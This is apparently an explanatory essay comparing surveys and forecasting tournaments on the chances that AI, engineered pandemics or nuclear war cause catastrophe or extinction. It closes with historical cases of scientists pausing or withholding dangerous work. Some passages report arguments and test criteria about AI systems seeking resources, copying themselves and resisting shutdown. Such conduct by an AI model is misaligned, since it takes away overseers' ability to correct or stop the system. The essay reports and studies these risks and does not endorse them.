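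*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, sets the lowest threshold for what counts as a disaster. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. Experts in a Delphi study see the group's answers between rounds and may revise their own, so some of the final agreement comes from the procedure. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nobody adds safeguards.

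If the eighteen risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. They are not independent, because one cyberattack might count under several headings. But the estimates are so high mainly because an event needs to cause only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses to count as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005. The lower of ÓhÉigeartaigh's two thresholds for a global catastrophe requires ten times as many deaths or a hundred times as much damage.

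With practical safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. At least two of these, environmental harm and unemployment, have no obvious way of causing extinction, though they can easily cost 100 billion dollars.

The smallest recent poll was by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It asked how plausible it was that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Thirty per cent said very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible. Its outcome is also the vaguest. A "major risk" might mean anything from a run of serious accidents to human extinction, so the answers can't be compared with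 estimates of the probability of extinction.

### Specialists in disease and nuclear weapons

No one has surveyed biologists the way AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers. The closest equivalent is *Assessing the bioweapons threat*, a Delphi study that Crystal Boddie and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2015. They asked 59 specialists, from microbiologists to national security officials, how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years. The average answer was just under 60%, but individual answers ranged from about 1% to 100%.

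A "large-scale" attack meant one that made more than a hundred people ill, so the forecasts were not about extinction. No publicly known attack of that size occurred in the ten years, which ended in 2025. This does not refute a 60% forecast, which allows a 40% chance of no attack, but it counts against the specialists who thought an attack certain. The spread of the forecasts matters more than their average, because the specialists' answers ran from one end of the scale to the other and almost none were close to the average.

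Ten years later the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity a more precise question. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports their estimates of the risk of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

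Most of the experts did not expect AI to do so well on the test before 2030, but a current model had already reached that level when the institute's partners tested it. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher figure already applied. They also thought most of the increase could be undone. Their median estimate fell back to 0.4% if companies had to screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI developers kept tighter control of their models.

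A conditional question like this is more useful than a plain forecast because it shows what the experts think would raise or lower the danger. The answers also showed that the experts knew less about AI than about viruses. An epidemics expert who expects advances in AI five years later than they arrive will also underestimate the combined threat from AI and biotechnology, even if the expert is right about the biology.

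The institute had surveyed 110 nuclear specialists the year before for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). Their median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima, was 5%. The median among 41 experienced forecasters, who had good records on other subjects but no special knowledge of nuclear weapons, was 1%.

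The specialists' estimate of 5% over 21 years is about 0.24% a year, roughly an eighth of David Gross's 2%. They may be less worried than Gross, but their estimate also covers only nuclear wars that kill more than 10 million people, while his covers any nuclear war. At 2% a year, the chance of a nuclear war by 2045 would be about 35%. If one in seven such wars killed more than 10 million people, that would give the specialists' 5%.

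### The surveys side by side

| Survey and sample | Question | Outcome | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008; small group at a conference | Probability | Extinction, by cause | By 2100 | Medians: AI 5%, engineered pandemic 2%, nuclear war 1% |
| Times Higher Education, 2017; 50 Nobel laureates | Which threat is biggest? | Not defined | None | Nuclear war 23%, disease 8%, AI two people |
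| Michael and colleagues, 2022; 327 language-technology researchers | Is it plausible? | AI catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | 36% agreed |
| AI Impacts, December 2024; 1,489 AI researchers | Probability | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 100 years in one version, none in the others | 51% gave at least 10%; median for the general version 10% |
| University College London; over 4,000 AI researchers | What worries you most? | Open | None | 3% named existential risk |
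| Field, 2025; 111 AI experts | Agree or disagree? | Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | None | 78% agreed |
| MIT Delphi study, late 2025; 272 AI experts | Probability of each of 24 risks | Over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 risks |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026; 59 people | Probability | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
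| Boddie and colleagues, 2015; 59 biosecurity specialists | Probability | Attack that makes over 100 people ill | Ten years | Average just under 60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025; 46 biology and biosecurity experts | Probability, then again if AI matches virologists | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | One year | Median 0.3%, then 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2024; 110 nuclear experts | Probability | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | By 2045 | Median 5% |

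The specialists on biological attack considered an attack that made a hundred people sick, while the specialists on nuclear war considered a war that killed ten million. Because of this difference, the last column is misleading on its own: it makes biological attack look like by far the greatest danger and nuclear war among the smallest.

Even the two surveys from the same institute can't be compared directly, because they use different death thresholds. A 1.5% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths amounts to 1 − 0.985^20, or 26%, over twenty years. The figure for nuclear weapons is 5%, but its threshold is a hundred times higher. If epidemics became three times rarer with every tenfold increase in deaths, an assumption made up for illustration, an epidemic that kills 10 million would be nine times rarer than one that kills 100,000. Its chance over twenty years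 would be about 3%. Epidemics therefore rank above nuclear weapons on the published figures but below them after this conversion, and nobody has good enough data on large epidemics to say whether the factor should be two, three or five.

Question wording makes a similar difference among AI researchers. Three per cent name existential risk as their greatest worry, but about half put its probability at 10% or more, so campaigners on either side can quote an accurate figure from a large survey.

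Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is surveyed, even when the question is nearly the same. The 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety who were surveyed before a summit on existential risk in February 2026 agreed to let others see their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The closest question in the AI Impacts surveys asked about the next hundred years, and the median answer in 2023 was 5%. Some of the gap may reflect two more years of progress in AI, since the leaders' median date for human-level AI was 2033. Most of it probably comes from the choice of respondents, because people who think the danger is small seldom make a career of preventing it.

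SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on filmed interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The makers of the interviews acknowledge that they found participants through their own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

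Specialists in AI safety have heard the arguments and objections many times, whereas many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had hardly thought about the question before being asked, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the specialists as biased and treat the wider profession as neutral. But the specialists are not a random sample of opinion, just as nuclear engineers were not a random sample of opinion on reactor safety, and outsiders had good reason to check the engineers' estimates. Outsiders have no accident record against which to check estimates for AI, so they can't tell how much of the difference between 5% and 25% comes from knowledge and how much from selection.

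## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

People who answer surveys rarely have to defend their estimates, and researchers seldom learn what would change anyone's mind. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose earlier contests had identified the first superforecasters, helped to run it. The organisers wanted to combine specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' judgement and see whether debate could bring the two groups to a common estimate. After four months, the groups' estimates still differed widely, especially on AI.

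### Rules of the tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters worked on 59 questions. Most of the experts came from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. The organisers also recruited through groups that work on existential risk, so these experts were probably more worried about such risks than their professions as a whole. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

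*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes four stages in the tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members of the combined teams debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. In the last stage, everyone could revise their forecasts once more. Teams also wrote down the best case for their median forecast and for higher and lower ones.

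The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history meets this definition of catastrophe. The Black Death killed about a fifth of the world's population, but it took decades.

The organisers rewarded accuracy on short-range questions and gave prizes for good written explanations. Forecasts for dates after 2030 would take too long to check, so the organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored highest. The hope is that people who predict others' forecasts well are also good at judging the future. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with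 the institute, cites some evidence for this on short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether it holds over decades.

The main tournament left out the risk of catastrophe or extinction from disease because the institute and its funders feared that a team trying to explain how a germ could kill everyone might write down something useful to a terrorist. Participants instead estimated this risk in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons or debate. Williams, who wrote up the disease results, reports that 14 specialists in biological risk completed the first survey and only seven completed the second.

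### Nuclear war first for catastrophe, AI first for extinction

The table gives the medians for the period to 2100. The figures for engineered pathogens come from the second survey. As with the 2008 survey, the last column divides the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure, and the result is just as rough.

| Threat | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Share of catastrophes ending in extinction |
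|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biological risk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They expected about one in six AI catastrophes to lead to extinction, compared with about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this is because an AI system, unlike a war, could search for survivors. Some teams doubted that it would, arguing that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would gain little from using the resources needed to kill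 them.

The experts' figures do not show the same split and put AI first for both outcomes. However, no single group produced this ranking, because about 30 AI specialists estimated the risk from AI and other specialists estimated the risks from their own subjects. A profession that worries more in general will therefore push its own technology up the list. The superforecasters' ranking is easier to interpret because largely the same people gave all the figures. According to Williams, when the institute pooled all the experts, they too put disease last of the three for both outcomes.

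The 33% for engineered pathogens is the strangest number in the table. The seven specialists' median estimates imply that one in three engineered pandemics that kill at least a tenth of humanity would go on to kill almost everyone, while the superforecasters' figures imply about one in eighty. The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen differ by a factor of 100, compared with about eight for AI and seven for nuclear war. This is also the only subject in the table that the two groups were not allowed to debate. The rule was sensible, but it means outsiders can't check whether the seven specialists had a good reason for their estimates.

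When the institute asked about particular causes, such as a laboratory leak or a state using a biological weapon, the two groups gave fairly similar answers. Williams offers two explanations for why they agreed more on these causes than on the overall risk. Some participants may not have connected their overall estimate with their estimates for each cause, or the experts may have been thinking of something the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on purpose. In the second case, part of the experts' estimate for biology would also belong to AI.

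The teams had centuries of records on natural diseases. Most estimated a 0.3% to 0.35% chance each year of a natural disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, or 20% to 24% by 2100. The experts and superforecasters both lowered this estimate, mainly because of modern medicine, but they disagreed about how much, with the experts settling on 8% and the superforecasters on 4%.

The superforecasters' ranking also depends on the date:

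| Superforecasters' medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through nuclear war | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe through AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For the years to 2030 they put nuclear war first on both outcomes. AI overtakes it on extinction only in the forecasts for 2050. A physicist who calls nuclear war the most urgent threat and a computer scientist who calls AI the gravest could both find support in this table. (It is hard to believe that anyone can tell a risk of one in a million from one in 100,000, so the 2030 extinction figures deserve less trust than the rest.)

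Toby Ord and the superforecasters both ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Ord's estimate of one in ten is 26 times theirs, but it also includes outcomes other than extinction. They disagreed about which threat ranks second. Ord rated engineered pandemics a far greater risk than nuclear war, while the superforecasters rated nuclear war seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction.

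The institute also asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, then the time of 100 new researchers, and then $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything. Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, before and after the tournament, except that the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear war in the final survey. So people who put the chance of extinction through AI below 1% still gave it the largest share of the extra money, presumably because they thought others were neglecting it. Readers of the 2023 statement on AI often missed this distinction between probability and priority.

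### Why the argument changed so few minds

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same prior beliefs must end up with the same probability if each knows the other's conclusion and trusts the other to be rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that this rarely settles real disputes because people start from different beliefs, and it is hard for everyone to know what everyone else honestly thinks.

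The tournament's organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, suggest a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). They think participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when there was less risk of an embarrassing result. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. These findings fit the explanation but concern only one side. Superforecasters have a reputation for caution, and they too risk no embarrassment by giving a very low number that nobody will ever check.

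Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the organisers asked him to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged him to look at more, which left little time for the few that mattered. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Many of his fellow superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was the usual hype, and in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, he couldn't find evidence that would persuade them otherwise.

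After the tournament, the institute ran a survey to test whether different expectations about AI progress explained the gap between the two groups. It asked people to suppose that by 2070 there would be AI systems able to replace human labour cheaply. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times as high. Expectations about progress therefore explain some of the gap, but most of it comes from disagreement about what AI would do once it arrived. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise describes much more agreement about near-term developments in AI than about its dangers.

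### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the outcomes with the forecasts. AI progressed much faster than both groups had expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
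|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

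Climate technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters had on both subjects, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology.

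The two groups were equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Those rules do well when most questions concern slow trends or unlikely events that don't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a reason to prefer the tournament's medians to any single participant's forecast.

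Superforecasters and experts tied on the short-range questions, so neither group's record is a reason to prefer its extinction estimates. Superforecasters are usually trusted over specialists because they have a better record, which they didn't have here. The institute also found almost no correlation between each person's short-range accuracy and their estimates of the long-range risks, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as alarmed as inaccurate ones.

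The superforecasters arguably did worst on AI, the subject on which the groups are furthest apart in absolute terms, which is some reason to give their AI forecasts less weight. By their own conditional estimates, a superforecaster who now expects powerful AI well before 2070 should raise their estimate of the risk towards 1%. But those errors alone don't justify moving from 0.38% to 3%, because forecasting how quickly AI improves is different from forecasting whether it kills people. Superforecasters whom METR questioned in 2025 don't seem to have raised their estimates at all. Asked for an intuitive impression rather than a worked-out forecast, they gave a median risk of 0.15% by 2100.

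### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute suspected that the tournament had given people too little time on AI, so in April and May 2023 it tried again with a smaller group. This time it used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 people worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were specialists, most of whom had been recommended or approved by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

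Participants read, wrote and argued online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's positions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a large population and a working economy would not count. This is narrower than many definitions of existential risk, and one participant lowered an estimate partly for that reason, after coming to think that a takeover was more likely than a collapse.

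| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics had little influence on even the small change in the worried group's estimates. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them did so, they said, because governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4 more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 was released just before the project began.

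The two sides understood each other's arguments but weren't convinced by them. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone to give the best arguments for both positions, and each side's account of the other closely matched that side's own. The worried participants knew the sceptics thought that killing everyone was hard and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew why the worried group thought almost any goal might lead an AI system to seek resources and resist shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

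Participants in such projects often fail to change their opponents' minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that might shift someone's estimate of the danger by 2100. They also considered questions that AI experts had proposed in a related project. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, report that its interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. For the collaboration, participants made quick forecasts on 33 cruxes and studied four in depth. For each one, they estimated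 how likely a yes was and what they would then think about the risk. The arithmetic has to satisfy one condition:

estimate now = chance of yes × estimate after a yes + chance of no × estimate after a no

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question for a worried person who puts the risk at 25%. It concerns a reassuring development that has a 20% chance of happening. The person's estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, these average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). For a sceptic at 1%, a comparable question about an alarming development would raise the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't.

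The same condition limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot also believe there is more than a one in ten chance of soon putting it above 1%, because that alone would make today's estimate higher than 0.1%. So the lack of large expected changes among the sceptics follows from their low starting estimates and isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find, by 2030, an AI system able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theory but said they would respond to a real demonstration, so a yes would alarm them, while the worried group would be reassured by a no because several more years would have passed without the danger appearing. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical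 pair of opponents by only about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Most other cruxes mattered to only one side. The worried group would change their minds mainly over progress in preventing misalignment. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was at least a small step towards such behaviour, and it would be useful to know how the same eleven sceptics viewed it. AI's effect on the economy over the next few years mattered little to either group.

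Each side also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. That may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something new. But it also means a whole community can keep its view because everyone is waiting for someone else to change first.

### What divided them

Both groups expected AI to keep advancing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

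The two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close over a long enough period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and widespread misery. Because this range is much broader than extinction alone, the groups agreed less closely than it appears. Still, the forecasts suggest that many of the sceptics see AI as a real danger that would develop slowly. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

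The difficulty of killing the last few survivors explains only part of the gap between the two groups. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the worried group's to 32%. The groups also disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals and whether governments and companies would respond in time.

These differences rested on two views of history. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that people adapt. The worried group pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and saw no reason to expect a less intelligent species to fare better. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle which view is right, which may be why the cruxes did so little to narrow the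 disagreement.

The study can show how people with the two views argue when both sides make an effort. It can't show how common either view is among scientists, because it had only 22 participants, who were chosen because they disagreed.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

A survey such as AI Impacts' can show that half its respondents put the danger at 10% or more, but not what would bring their estimates down to 1% or whether a good opponent in a debate could persuade them. Participants in the tournament and the collaboration gave their reasons and answered the questions again after debate. The tournament also included short-term questions that events could settle, but the extinction forecasts themselves still can't be tested.

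A common way to score a forecast is to square the distance between the probability and the result:

penalty = (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

If humanity survives to 2100, the experts' 3% forecast will receive a penalty of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 0.00001, both nearly perfect scores. On the Olympiad medal question, the same rule gives penalties of 0.84 and 0.95, a gap over a hundred times as large. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The lowest forecast therefore wins whenever scoring is possible, so a prize for accuracy on extinction would pay people to answer zero.

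Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be very weak evidence about which group had been right. Someone who today thinks the two groups equally likely to have the correct figure for AI should favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3% if humanity is still alive then.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned of this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* three months before the tournament opened, writing that feedback comes too slowly and that good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring was an attempt at such a proxy, and its results lean towards the sceptics. The 20% of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction through AI. The top 20% of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters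 scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may know each other's views well without being better at predicting what AI will do.

The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. Others concern the use of nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. The institute can then check again whether people's accuracy over eight years is related to their views about 2100.

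## What scientists did about the dangers they named

Dropping an experiment or leaving a job because of a danger is usually better evidence of belief than signing a statement or answering a survey, because the scientist gives something up right away, while a forecaster who puts the chance of human extinction at 3% loses nothing if the figure is wrong. But people also stop work because they are near retirement or the public is angry, and two people with the same fear may act in opposite ways.

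### Physicists and the secret of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium nuclei could split. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and suspected him of wanting money, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

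News of fission reached New York in January 1939, and Szilard took his proposal to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down something he thought would probably never happen, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

The fact most worth hiding was the number of neutrons that a splitting nucleus releases, because those neutrons can split other nuclei. If each fission causes *k* more on average, then

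fissions in the *n*th round = *k*^*n*

Below *k* = 1 the reaction dies out. At *k* = 2, eighty rounds would split nearly a kilogram of uranium.

By mid-March, Fermi and Szilard's group in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons, and the French had published their result. German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. At the end of the month, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

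Prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington backed the plan, as did Niels Bohr, with doubts. Joliot-Curie refused. In the American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth attributes the refusal to a single published letter, but Weart found several reasons in private papers and interviews. Joliot-Curie believed in the open fellowship of scientists and thought that power stations would come long before bombs. He feared that his group might lose the money to develop power stations if others published first. The request came from two refugees, with no word from Fermi or Bohr. An American press release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group made the French discovery first, so Joliot-Curie thought the news was already out.

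On 22 April the French team published its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, though the true figure is about 2.5. Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries. Szilard's plan had needed every group to agree. As a hypothetical example, if ten laboratories each had a 90% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten kept it would be 0.9^10, or about 35%.

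Szilard had failed to persuade physicists to withhold their results, but they began to do so after the war started. In early 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also wanted Columbia to suppress Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but Columbia's George Pegram asked him to keep the result quiet. German physicists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on it, and tried to use heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of. By that summer a committee of American physicists under Gregory Breit was checking every fission paper before publication, with no government involvement.

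Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the secrecy had a drawback. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

Szilard's campaign shows that he believed an atomic bomb was possible when most of his colleagues did not. He feared that Hitler would get one, and with Einstein he pressed the United States to start work on its own bomb. The campaign doesn't show that he feared for human survival.

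Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944 for the same reason. He left at the end of that year, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. He had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could hardly influence them. He spent the rest of his career in medical physics, signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and helped found Pugwash.

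In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman to weigh the moral questions before using the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, made every effort to keep it from Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum. The petition did not reach Truman before he decided how to use the bomb. Edward Teller meant to support Szilard, but Robert Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Physicists had less control over the bomb by then than in 1939, when a few of them could have withheld the knowledge behind it.

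### Biologists who paused

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. After other scientists objected that the altered bacteria might infect people and spread cancer, Berg put the experiment off.

In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to do the same with two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Several signatories were giving up work they could have done themselves, in a field where being first might bring a Nobel Prize. Nobody is known to have broken the pause.

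About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not live outside the lab. The group kept a few experiments off limits, including those that used DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules in 1976 and began to relax them within three years.

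The feared epidemic of altered gut bacteria never happened. The precautions are unlikely to be the reason, because researchers did most of their gene splicing after the rules had been relaxed, and it still caused no such outbreak. Berg's group had probably overestimated this danger, as James Watson, one of the signatories, came to think. Researchers lost less than a year on most of the work, a small loss given that nobody yet knew how serious the danger was.

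The Asilomar conference also left out biological weapons. The Soviet Union had recently set up a secret organisation, Biopreparat, which went on to use genetic engineering to develop such weapons. Rival laboratories doing open research followed Berg, but the people Joshua Lederberg had worried about did not.

In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, written with Pinker, Rees (2021) doubts that a similar agreement would hold today, because biology is now more global and commercial. The closest later attempt at one concerned bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so it could pass between ferrets through the air. They wanted to know which natural mutations to watch for, but critics feared that such a virus might escape or terrorists might copy it.

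In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. Their pause is weaker evidence of fear than Berg's, because they were mostly responding to other people's alarm. They said they wanted time to explain the precautions they were taking and the benefits of their work, and Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups already had their main results, which they published that year. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017.

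Some of the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria gave up more. Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell with government funding, but she stopped and helped to write the 2024 warning. Critics doubt that such bacteria could feed themselves in nature, but they can hardly accuse her of promoting her own research. Stopping was easier for her, however, because she could turn to other kinds of artificial cell and no company was waiting to sell a mirror one.

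### Resignations from AI companies

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. He added that Google had behaved responsibly. He was 75 and had already earned a great deal from the work, so he gave up fairly little by leaving. But his departure helped readers judge his warnings, since he no longer had an employer to please.

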